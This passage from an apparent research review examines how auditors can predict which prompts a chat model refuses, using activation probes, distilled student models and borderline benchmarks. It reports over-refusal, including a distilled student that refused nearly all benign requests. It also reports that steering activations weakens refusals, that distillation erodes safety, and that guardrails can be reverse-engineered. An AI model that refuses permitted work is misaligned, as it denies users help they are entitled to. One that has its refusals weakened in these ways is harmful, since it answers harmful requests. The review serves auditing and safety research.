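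The last token is a natural place to probe because a chat model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Ashok and May found that probes did little better than chance on tokens from the first quarter of the question and improved sharply at the final tokens. Early layers generally gave poor predictions. Whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the task.

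A probe's score on its own training prompts can be meaningless. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, each layer produces 2,048 activations per token. With only a few hundred prompts, a linear probe with that many weights can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reduces the risk of overfitting by compressing the activations to 16 numbers before fitting the probe, and tests the probe on prompts left out of training.

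Kazei also notes that a probe should do well at the last layer because the activations there are only one linear step away from the model's scores for its first token. If refusals tend to start with the same few words, the probe can partly measure how likely the model is to begin with them. But those opening words don't always lead to a refusal. Adjusting Qwen3-1.7B's activations along the probe's direction could make it start every reply like a refusal, yet only about a third of the replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer.

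### How well probes predict refusals

Ashok and May's early-warning probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold that gives at least 90% accuracy on held-out prompts. If no threshold meets that standard, it makes no predictions. The probe made predictions for 83% of cases on WildJailbreak, 15% on KnownUnknown, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and 44% on SelfAware, a similar set.

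The probe's usefulness depends on the share of prompts it can decide. Out of every 100 WildJailbreak prompts, an operator would need to run the target in full on only 17, and at most about eight of the probe's predictions would be wrong. Out of every 100 KnownUnknown prompts, the operator would still need to run the target on 85.

The 90% figure is an average over both kinds of prediction. Suppose 80% of a probe's confident predictions are that the model will answer, and 95% of those are right. The other 20% are that it will refuse, and 70% of those are right. The probe meets the 90% standard, but 30% of its predicted refusals are wrong. An operator who cares more about one kind of error should set a separate threshold for it.

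Ashok and May compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that probes predicted the behaviour of larger models better. They also tested probes on datasets left out of training, but only for multiple-choice questions and for judging whether a text is positive or negative, not for refusals. In those tests, using the probe's prediction when its confidence was high reduced computation by 81% on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

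The highest agreement comes from *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025), which fitted a probe to reasoning models. The probe used logistic regression on last-layer activations, and 256 training examples were enough for more than 95% agreement on held-out ones. However, all the refused requests came from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and all the answered ones came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. A probe could therefore score well by recognising harm, topic or even writing style, without learning anything about which harmful requests the model answers.

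Yin and colleagues' later measurements suggest that their probe detected more than harm. They applied it to each token as a model reasoned about harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the reply. The request was equally harmful throughout, so there is no obvious reason why the output of a probe that detected only harm would change. In models with good safety training, the probability fell little or not at all.

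Because of the drop, a probe used as a surrogate can give opposite predictions depending on where it reads. A probe that reads the middle of the reasoning would predict a refusal for many requests that the weaker models go on to answer, and the same may be true of one that reads the end of the prompt. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model can refuse far more with its reasoning switched off.

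*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) tested a probe on a more demanding mixture of 5,234 prompts from seven public datasets, including attempts to get around safety training, harmless requests that models often refuse, and ordinary conversations. The target refused 52% of them. The probe read the target's last layer at the end of its reasoning and agreed with the target on 89.2% of test prompts. That is about 37 points better than always predicting a refusal, compared with a gain of seven points in the ChatGPT experiment. If the probe predicted refusals at the target's own rate, its kappa was about 0.78.

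Two papers mainly about attacks also report agreement figures. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 above 0.80 on ordinary prompts for classifiers that used as little as 20% of the target's layers. However, one target refused 707 of the 1,000 prompts in one test set, so always predicting a refusal would have an F1 of 0.83 there. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a rule matching rate above 0.92 for copies of three commercial systems' moderation rules, but that rate is based on multiple-choice questions about values, not on refusals.

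### What access to activations adds

The next table compares the surrogates for safety refusals. The baseline is the score for always predicting the target's more common decision.

| Surrogate | What it reads | Labelled prompts | Agreement with the target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuter and Schulze | The question | 10,000 for training | 75.9% | About 69% |
| Chen and colleagues | The prompt | About 4,000 for training | Not reported | Not reported |
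| Ashok and May (WildJailbreak) | Activations at the end of the prompt | Up to 50,000 for training | Over 90% on the 83% of cases it decides | Not reported |
| Yin and colleagues | Activations at the last token | 256 for training | Over 95% | Not reported |
| *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* | Activations at the end of reasoning | 5,234, including test prompts | 89.2% | 52% |

The probes have higher scores, but the studies also differ in their targets, their prompts and their definitions of refusal. The choice of prompts alone can produce differences this large. In the ChatGPT experiment, a classifier that always predicted ChatGPT would answer would be right on 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, a gap of 40 points. Nobody knows how BERT would have done on AdvBench and UltraChat, but a list of suspicious words might separate most of those prompts.

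In theory, probing activations at the end of the prompt does not raise the agreement ceiling. Apart from small rounding differences, the prompt and the model's weights determine those activations, so they contain no information about a particular run that the prompt lacks. A prompt classifier with enough capacity and data could make the same predictions. But a probe should need fewer labels, because the activations already reflect how the target processes the prompt, including any effects of safety training.

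The label counts fit that explanation but don't prove it. Ashok and May often needed fewer than a thousand examples, and Yin and colleagues used 256, compared with 10,000 for the ChatGPT surrogate. But an easy set of prompts also takes fewer examples to learn. Separating the two causes would require training both kinds of surrogate on the same prompts with increasing numbers of labels.

That ceiling does not apply to a probe that reads the target's activations after it has reasoned, because those activations can reveal whether a particular run is heading toward a refusal. The 89.2% in *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* may therefore depend on information unavailable to a classifier that sees only the prompt.

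Kazei provides the most direct evidence on what activations add, because it compares probes with text-only classifiers on the same questions and labels. However, the refusals in this experiment are admissions of ignorance, not safety refusals. The task was to predict whether each of three small models would decline a factual question or answer it wrongly. Qwen3-1.7B gave 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers, so always predicting a wrong answer would be correct 73.2% of the time. The text-only classifiers used features such as the question's words, length and topic, and in one case a human estimate of its difficulty.

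| Model | Probe's lead over the best text-only classifier |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 points |

The probe's lead for Llama is within the variation between data splits. But on two other sets of questions, a probe on the same model led by 18 to 25 points. The gain from activations therefore depends heavily on the questions as well as the model. Kazei notes that the comparison slightly favours the probe, because its score is the best of 29 layers and the text-only score is the best of only four classifiers. This alone could produce a lead of a point or two.

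The larger leads are good evidence that a probe can use information that simple text features miss. For Qwen3-1.7B, the text-only classifiers could even use a strong cue, since the model refused only questions about things after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. But the comparison did not include a pretrained language model such as BERT, which might have closed part of the gap.

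Access to a model's activations probably adds less when predicting safety refusals. A classifier can often identify a dangerous request from its wording, but it can rarely predict from a question's wording whether a small model knows an obscure fact. The 7 to 16 point advantage for Qwen and Gemma is therefore a poor estimate of what an auditor would gain from activations when predicting which harmful requests a model refuses.

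A better test would train a prompt classifier and a probe on the same safety prompts and labels, using a modern language model for the classifier. The test prompts should range from easy to hard, like the five levels of harm that Gondil used when asking chat models to predict their own refusals. The researcher could also train a second probe to predict the target's refusals from the activations of an unrelated open model. If both probes did equally well, the probe's advantage over the classifier would come from a good representation of the prompt, which an outside auditor could get from any capable open model. If the probe on the target did better, the difference would measure what the target's activations add.

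## Whether distilled chat models keep their teacher's refusals

An auditor who wants a surrogate that writes full replies can distil the target model (the teacher) into a smaller chat model (the student). The student can learn the teacher's tone and much of its knowledge but still refuse quite different requests. In most experiments so far, the student's refusals depended heavily on its earlier safety training and on details of the distillation, so they are weak evidence of what the teacher refuses.

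### Why distillation can miss refusals

The distillation loss is averaged over the training prompts, so it penalises a student for differing from its teacher only on those kinds of prompts. Developers often distil on everyday instructions, which a teacher almost never refuses. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, distilled several small models on 51,760 such prompts and found almost no refusals in the training data.

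Suppose a teacher refuses 50 of 50,000 training prompts, and its refusals average 30 tokens while its answers average 300. Refusals then make up 1,500 of about 15 million training tokens, or 0.01%, so a student could get every refusal wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

How the student treats a harmful request depends largely on the model it started from. A model with no safety training rarely refuses. A student that starts as a finished chat model has refusals from its own developer's training, and distillation can weaken them without replacing them with the teacher's.

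### The effect of the prompt template

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured this weakening in three teacher-student pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They distilled each student on about 11,400 harmless examples from Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. The loss gave equal weight to Dolly's reference answers and the teacher's token probabilities.

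They varied only the prompt template, the text that surrounds each request. A chat template marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. Their plain template presents the request as ordinary text under a heading. They tested every student with the chat template, as in normal use. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the students complied with on two of the four benchmarks. The last column covers students trained only on the reference answers, without a teacher.

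| Student and benchmark | Before training | Distilled, plain template | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
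| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

The chat template weakened the students' refusals more in every row and on the other two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, although no student complied with more than 11% of requests on those two after distillation. The chat template also made the students better at following instructions, so a developer who looked only at usefulness would choose it.

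Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a chat model learns to link its refusals to the markers between turns, and that training on thousands of harmless examples with the same markers, all answered, may overwrite this link. Their measurements of the students' activations fit this explanation. For each student, they computed a "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In the Gemma student, this direction stayed almost the same after distillation with the plain template (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical) but changed a lot with the chat template (0.53).

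The last column of the table suggests that the teacher caused little of the Qwen student's loss of refusals, since the student lost about as many without a teacher. The same is true of the Gemma student on SORRY-Bench. The Llama student on HarmBench is the clearest exception.

Budathoki and colleagues also tested giving the teacher and the student different templates. The Gemma student complied with 51.4% of SORRY-Bench requests when both models used the chat template, but with only 18.3% when the student alone used it and 16.9% when the teacher alone did. They concluded that the student's template matters most, but these results fit better with a large loss of refusals occurring only when both models use the chat template.

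One possible reason is that the teacher had also lost refusals. The paper's appendix describes the teachers as fine-tuned, and fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on Dolly with the chat template raised its compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the Gemma student learned from that fine-tuned teacher, its 51.4% compliance may be fairly close to its teacher's. A loss of refusals in the teacher can't explain the Llama student's 39.8% compliance on HarmBench, since its teacher complied with only 15.7% of requests after the same fine-tuning.

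### What harmless replies can carry

Harmless training data can still pass on something about a teacher's refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter teachers by shifting their activations against the refusal direction as they wrote. They collected the teachers' replies to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students from the same model family on them. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered unsafely, and computed

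transfer = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate).

The control student learned from the normal teacher's replies to the same prompts. At the strongest setting, the weakened Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 requests, compared with 4 for the normal teacher. Its student gave 60 and the control student gave 6, so the transfer was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61. The Llama student barely changed until its teacher was badly compromised. When the teacher gave 45 unsafe answers, the student gave 5. At the strongest setting, the transfer was 0.32.

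König and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a control that shifted the teachers' activations in a random direction, so some of the students' change may come from training on the output of any disturbed model. They also note earlier work suggesting that such transfer may fail between models with different base architectures. An auditor of a closed model usually has to use a student from another family, and so can't assume the effect will occur.

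Student models can also resemble each other because they share a teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from the reasoning of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and gave them to a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. The two models refused or complied in broadly similar ways. The researchers suggest that both may have inherited from DeepSeek-R1 the link between how the reasoning opens and whether the model refuses.

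### Adding refusals to the training data

Training a student on prompts that the teacher refuses can make the student's answers less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open chat models on the replies of a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1%. The Gemma student's rate rose from 5.0% before training to 21.6% after it, and the Qwen student's from 5.7% to 8.3%. The Llama student's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which could be due to chance.

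Part of the problem may be o1-mini's "boundary" replies, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive historical event. A judge model classed 33% of o1-mini's replies as boundary cases and 57% as simple refusals. A student can learn from the boundary replies to engage with dangerous topics without learning where the teacher stops. When the researchers removed these replies, the damage shrank or reversed. For a surrogate, however, removing them would discard the examples closest to the refusal boundary.

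Adding refusals can also teach a student to decline too readily. Rath added multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was "unknown" to a small model's training data. When these made up 1% of the data, the model chose "Cannot be determined" on 63% of science questions that all had a definite answer, up from 14% before training. Its accuracy stayed the same when that option wasn't offered, so it had apparently learned to choose the option whenever it was available. Refusing on safety grounds is a different behaviour, but a student trained on a narrow set of refusals could learn a similarly crude rule.

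### Feedback on the student's own replies

In the methods described so far, the student learns from text that a teacher or a person wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own reply, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. The student can therefore learn from mistakes that the teacher would never make.

Whether a student model keeps its teacher's refusals depends on how the distillation loss compares the two models. A token-level loss compares their next-token probabilities at each point in the reply. A sequence-level loss compares the probabilities they give to whole replies. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) tested both in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. They used about 6,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half benign.

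The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. After sequence-level training, the student refused nearly all requests, both benign and harmful. With token-level training, its refusal rates moved towards the teacher's, falling on benign requests and rising on harmful ones. The same happened with a Gemma pair, where the teacher refused 12% of benign requests and the sequence-level student refused nearly all of them.

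Strauss and colleagues trace the over-refusal to what they call a future agreement bias. They prove that, at each point in a reply, a sequence-level update pushes the student towards an altered version of the teacher's probabilities:

altered probability of token v ∝ P(v) × e^(−D(v)),

where P(v) is the teacher's probability for v, and D(v) is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions over everything that could follow v. The update therefore favours tokens after which the two models already agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose them.

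Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student and teacher differ little over the rest of a reply that begins with one. A helpful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, so small differences add up. Suppose the teacher refuses a benign request with probability 0.2, and that D is 1 after the start of a refusal and 6 after the start of an answer. The weights are 0.2 × e^(−1) = 0.0736 for refusing and 0.8 × e^(−6) = 0.0020 for answering. After normalization, these weights give a refusal probability of 97%, and the update pushes the student towards it.

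The bias would disappear if the student could match the teacher's answers perfectly, but a small student rarely can. The bias persisted when Strauss and colleagues let the Qwen models reason before replying. One student, asked for the best way to exterminate computer viruses, reasoned that the question was safe and then wrote "I refuse to answer."

These prompts told the models to refuse anything they considered unsafe. The Gemma teacher refused 32% of benign requests under one wording of that instruction and 12% under another. A student trained to match a teacher under one wording may therefore be a poor surrogate for it under another.

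An on-policy student can also refuse far less than its teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers steered the teacher so strongly towards safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learned to be safer from it but did not over-refuse. This is good for a developer, but as a surrogate the student would wrongly predict the teacher's response to almost all of those instructions.

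Auditors of Claude or GPT-5 can't train a student on those models' token probabilities, because outsiders don't have access to them. They can only train it on the target's written replies, the method that made the students of o1-mini less safe.

### Passing on safety from pretraining

Some developers build safety into pretraining by rewriting dangerous web pages as safe text, refusals or educational articles. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation can transfer this safety to another model. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, which was pretrained this way, and their main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart with ordinary pretraining. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over four benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning it on school maths problems.

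| Model | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after the usual safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student, distilled on the teacher's replies | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student, usual safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |

The on-policy student kept much more of its safety than the other students, but less than the teacher. Larger Llama students, which split text into different tokens from the teacher, ended at about 12%, compared with 17% to 19% without distillation.

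The low rates before maths training are weak evidence that the students had copied their teacher, because every student also trained on a standard set of safety examples, which alone brought the rate down to 2.58%. The difference after maths training is more informative because it shows that two models with the same score can respond very differently to the same later training.

### Equal refusal rates and equal decisions

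A surrogate has to refuse the same prompts as its target, but two models with equal refusal rates can refuse different prompts. For example, a teacher and a student could each refuse 20 of 100 prompts but have only 8 refusals in common, in which case they would disagree on 24 prompts.

| | Student refuses | Student answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher refuses | 8 | 12 |
| Teacher answers | 12 | 68 |

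The teacher and student each refuse 20 of the 100 prompts, but they disagree on 24. The student predicts only 40% of the teacher's refusals, and its kappa is 0.25. A surrogate that always predicted an answer would agree with the teacher on 80 prompts, four more than the student.

If the teacher refuses a fraction a of prompts, the student refuses a fraction b, and both refuse a fraction s, they disagree on a + b − 2s. The refusal rates a and b limit the disagreement but don't determine it, because they don't determine s. In the template experiment, the Qwen teacher complied with 38.8% of SORRY-Bench requests and the student distilled with the chat template complied with 41.0%, so the two could disagree on anything from about 2% to 80% of the requests. Before distillation, the student complied with 36.3%, which was about as close to the teacher's rate, so the rates don't show whether distillation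 brought their decisions closer together.

Compliance rates tightly limit how often two models can disagree only when both rates are near 0% or 100%. Shang's teacher and on-policy student each complied with 0.62% of HarmBench requests before maths training, so they could have disagreed on at most 1.24% of them. But a surrogate that always predicted non-compliance would do just as well on those requests.

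Compliance rates, like OpenAI's published safety scores, don't separate refusals from other safe replies. When Budathoki and colleagues altered the activations of a Llama student model, 9 of its 40 replies became repetitive or off-topic, and the judge counted these as safe.

Budathoki, Strauss, Shang, König, Zhang and their colleagues all report rates, as does *SafeSteer*, but none reports how often the student and teacher made the same decision on the same prompt. Rath compares decisions item by item, but mainly between the student before and after distillation. The test used 12,148 multiple-choice questions about people. Each question gave too little information to answer, so "unknown" was always correct.

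Before distillation, Gemma 2 2B chose "unknown" 77% of the time. Distillation barely changed this rate, but the model now named a person on 10% to 15% of the questions where it had chosen "unknown" before, so it must have begun choosing "unknown" on a similar number of other questions. In a simulation with another model, Rath moved 5% of such choices to different questions while keeping the totals fixed. Scores based on overall rates detected the change in 10% to 13% of trials, while item-by-item scores detected it in at least 95%.

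Some disagreement between single runs comes from chance. If a teacher refused each of 100 prompts with probability 0.2, a perfect copy would disagree with it on 32 of them on average, more than the 24 in the example. Rath therefore first measured what share of each undistilled model's "unknown" answers became stereotyped ones when the random seed changed. The share was 0.3% for Gemma 2 2B but 27% for OLMo 2 1B, another small model. After distillation, Gemma's share was 6 to 8 points higher, far more than chance would produce. OLMo's answers varied too much between seeds to show whether distillation had preserved them.

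## Why surrogates fail most on borderline prompts

A surrogate can fail near the refusal boundary for two reasons. On some prompts, the target's decision to refuse or answer varies between runs, so no surrogate can predict every reply. On others, the decision is the same in every run, but a small change in wording reverses it. Researchers often call both kinds of prompt borderline, but a better surrogate can reduce errors only on the second kind.

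### Separating chance from wording

The agreement ceiling means that even the best surrogate is wrong about a single run with probability 1 − m, where m is the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x). A surrogate that predicts the less likely outcome is wrong with probability m, which is 2m − 1 higher. Averaged over the test prompts, its expected error is

average of (1 − m) + average of w(2m − 1),

where w is 1 on prompts where the surrogate picks the less likely outcome and 0 elsewhere. Only the target's randomness affects the first average. A perfect surrogate would reduce the second to zero.

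Suppose a test set has 40 prompts that the target refuses with probability 0.5 and 60 that it refuses with probability 0.01 or 0.99, and the surrogate predicts the less likely outcome on 15 of those 60. The target's randomness causes 40 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.01 = 20.6 expected errors, and the surrogate's mistakes add 15 × 0.98 = 14.7. The surrogate agrees with about 65% of single runs of the target, and the best possible surrogate would agree with about 79%.

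To learn how much wording matters for a particular target, an evaluator can write several versions of a request and run each one many times. If version i has refusal probability p_i, and the average over versions is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i.

The left side is the total variation in the target's decisions. The average on the right measures chance, and the variance measures the effect of wording. If the target always refuses two of four versions and always answers the other two, the total is 0.25, all from wording. If it refuses each version half the time, the total is still 0.25, but all from chance.

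Chance alone changes a fair number of refusal decisions, as *The Instability of Safety* found for harmful prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* measured this for newer models and less harmful prompts. In its August 2026 tests, six models received benchmark prompts, and each refused prompt was repeated four times unless it was plainly harmful. Of about 4,500 pairs of model and prompt, at least 399 (9%) drew both refusals and other replies. The true share of borderline prompts is probably higher, because four repeats will miss some of them.

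Rewording a prompt can also reverse a model's decision when chance plays almost no part. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) expanded 2,000 prompts that resemble dangerous ones into a set of about 10,000 by adding paraphrases. They ran every prompt at temperature 0 and compared each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted ones. A "confusion" score measured how differently the model processed the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours.

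Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused a little under 5% of the prompts, but many of Mistral's refusals had a high confusion score and almost none of Qwen's did. Qwen's refusal boundary might therefore be easier for a surrogate to reproduce. However, the score measures reversals only indirectly, because it also rises when the accepted prompts vary more in wording. The paraphrases also had to pass only a loose similarity test, so some may have changed the prompt's meaning.

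Anonto and colleagues conclude that refusals of risky-looking prompts are more consistent than refusals of safe paraphrases, but the amount of wording a prompt shares with the original explains their figures better. Among prompts close in meaning to the original but worded differently, about 28% of refusals had high confusion scores, whether the prompt looked risky or not. Among low-risk prompts that kept more of the original wording, the share was 59%. The differently worded groups contained fewer than 20 refusals each, so neither explanation is secure. If shared wording is the cause, surrogates that rely on individual words will do especially badly, because the prompts they need to tell apart contain mostly the same words.

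### A bound on where a surrogate can disagree

Surrogate errors collect near the boundary because a small difference in score can change the decision only there. Let t(x) be the target's score for prompt x, such as its refusal probability, and s(x) the surrogate's. Each model refuses when its score is at least a threshold θ. When the score is refusal probability, θ = ½ gives the target's majority decision. If the two scores never differ by more than η, the decisions can differ only on prompts where t(x) is within η of θ.

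To prove this, suppose the target refuses and the surrogate predicts an answer. Then s(x) < θ ≤ t(x), so

t(x) − θ < t(x) − s(x) ≤ η.

If instead the target answers and the surrogate predicts a refusal, then t(x) < θ ≤ s(x), so

θ − t(x) ≤ s(x) − t(x) ≤ η.

In both cases t(x) lies within η of θ.

A surrogate whose predicted refusal probabilities are always within 0.1 of the target's can miss the target's majority decision only on prompts that the target refuses 40% to 60% of the time. If 2% of ordinary traffic falls in that range, the surrogate matches at least 98% of majority decisions. If 40% of a benchmark falls in that range, the surrogate is guaranteed to match only 60%, even though its probabilities are still within 0.1 of the target's.

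No real surrogate's score stays within a small η of the large model's score on every prompt. If the difference exceeds η on a share δ of prompts, the disagreement rate is at most δ plus the share of prompts within η of the threshold. A low average difference does not guarantee a small δ. If the scores differ by 0.02 on average, as many as 20% of prompts could be off by 0.1. If 2% of prompts are within 0.1 of the threshold, the bound guarantees only 78% agreement.

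Wording-sensitive prompts are a likely source of these large errors. Suppose the target refuses one version of a request with probability 0.98 and a close paraphrase with probability 0.02. A surrogate that can't distinguish the two might give both a probability of 0.5, which would be off by 0.48 on each. Neither prompt is near the target's threshold, so measuring how often the target's decision changes when the same prompt is repeated would not reveal the problem.

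### When chat models predict their own refusals

Gondil had chat models predict their own refusals, and the predictions were much less reliable near the boundary. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, such as weapons and fraud, and each was worded three ways. Gondil grouped the requests by the share of wordings the model refused. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Share of wordings refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
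|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Unlike a trained surrogate, a chat model predicting its own refusals has the target's full knowledge but hasn't been trained on examples of those refusals, so a surrogate could do better or worse. Still, the drop in the middle rows is what we would expect from the score bound.

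Accuracy in the middle rows should be compared with 66.7%, because when a model refuses one or two of three wordings, always guessing the more common outcome is right on two of the three. If chance alone decided which wording got the less common outcome, no predictor could expect to beat that figure. With roughly 100 predictions on these mixed requests, the margin of error is about eight points. Sonnet 4.5 beat 66.7% by 11 to 12 points, so it could probably predict to some extent which wordings it would refuse. GPT-5.2 did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, either because its decisions were mostly chance or because it couldn't predict which wordings would change them.

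Gondil also reports that d′, which measures how well predictions separate refusals from answers, falls by 40% to 75% at the boundary. For GPT-5.2, it dropped from 1.78 on requests the model almost never refused (the 0–20% group) to 0.51 on those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. The 1.78 is probably an artefact. A request with three results can only be in the 0–20% group if none of them was a refusal, so there is no hit rate to measure. The usual correction for empty counts sets the hit rate to one half, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 with GPT-5.2's 3.6% false-alarm rate. The model's overall d′ of 2.40 is a fairer comparison, and it is also far above 0.51.

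Three runs per request can hardly produce a refusal share between 40% and 60%, so the lack of such shares doesn't show that true ambiguity is rare. The number of mixed requests is more informative. GPT-5.2 had 75 of them, the Claude models 32 to 38 each, and Llama 18. If a model refuses each wording of a request with probability one half, three runs give a mixed result 75% of the time. GPT-5.2's 75 mixed requests could therefore come from 100 requests, a third of the whole set, that it refuses at random half the time. They could also come from 75 requests where it always responds the same way to a given wording but refuses only some of the wordings. Repeating each wording would have distinguished these possibilities.

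People judged poorly which requests would be borderline for the models. The refusal rate was only 0.3% on requests that Gondil had labelled "borderline", but 57% on those labelled "likely harmful". Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong on 9.0% of the "borderline" requests and 20.7% of the "likely harmful" ones. The difficult topics also varied by model. Claude's predictions about hate speech were at least 98.9% correct, while GPT-5.2's were 82.2% correct, its worst result on any topic. An evaluator therefore can't pick a target's borderline prompts by reading them or by reusing another model's.

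### Harder inputs in model extraction

Earlier research on image classifiers found the same pattern. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) trained target networks for 100 passes through the data and saved a copy after each pass. They defined an image's hardness as the point in training after which its predicted label stopped changing. An image that the network labels "cat" from the fourth pass onwards is easy, and one whose label still changes at the 95th is hard.

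They then built surrogates with four extraction methods and measured agreement in ten groups of test images, from easiest to hardest. For every method, agreement fell as the images got harder. It was also much lower on images that the target misclassified than on those it got right. These findings overlap, since targets make more mistakes on hard images. One of the networks classified 99.9% of the easiest group correctly and only 55% of the hardest.

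The target's mistakes matter particularly for refusals, because they include refusals of harmless requests, which an auditor of over-refusal wants to find. But the image results probably exaggerate how hard these mistakes are to reproduce. With ten or a hundred categories, a surrogate can differ from the target's wrong answer in many ways, instead of the single way possible with two labels.

Hardness was fairly similar across network designs, with a correlation of about 0.77 on the easier dataset and 0.69 on the harder one. An auditor might therefore be able to identify hard prompts without querying the chat model, by watching when the surrogate's predictions settle during training. But the networks in that comparison all learned from the same images and labels, and a surrogate and a chat model have much less in common.

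A newer paper, *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), connects the errors directly to the target's threshold. Its surrogates are short scorecards that predict whether an image model will assign a picture to a given class, such as "school bus". Across 20 randomly chosen classes, they agreed with the model 98.4% of the time, with accepted and rejected pictures given equal weight as groups, but most of the rejected pictures were easy. When only pictures from the five most similar classes were used, agreement fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. Agreement was 99% to 100% where the image model's score was far from its threshold and 51% to 80% where it was close, although few pictures fell in the close range.

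### How researchers build borderline test sets

Few random prompts fall near the boundary, so researchers look for ones that do. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, in ten categories such as figures of speech and video games. They then edited these slightly to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, one safe prompt is about killing a Python process, and its counterpart is about killing a person.

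Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", meaning the model reacted too strongly to particular words. A simple word-based surrogate might have predicted many of those refusals, but it would be less accurate for a target model that relies more on context.

Newer models answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. In the August 2026 tests reported in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of them. A surrogate that always predicts that the model will answer would therefore be right at least 97% of the time. FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, is still a useful test because the same models refused 15% to 45% of its prompts.

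In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the search for safe prompts that models refuse. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one as five that should be safe to answer. Three other models voted on whether the rewrites were harmless, which left 80,000 prompts. The hard set contains about 1,000 of these, each refused by at least three large models.

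The way the hard set was selected limits what a surrogate's score on it can show. Several chat models refuse these prompts, so a surrogate could score well by learning what chat models generally refuse. The set probably lacks requests that only one company's model refuses, which would reveal the most about that company's policy. If the target was one of the models used for selection, some prompts were also chosen because it happened to refuse them once, which inflates its measured refusal rate.

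Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* that much of the 80,000-prompt set isn't near the boundary. In the models they examined, the internal representations of many of its prompts are close to those of ordinary harmless prompts. To build their own set, MORBench, they found the direction in a model's activations from harmful prompts to harmless prompts that models often refuse. They then kept the rewrites of harmful prompts that had moved furthest from the originals in that direction. Repeating this for several models gave 8,400 prompts in seven languages.

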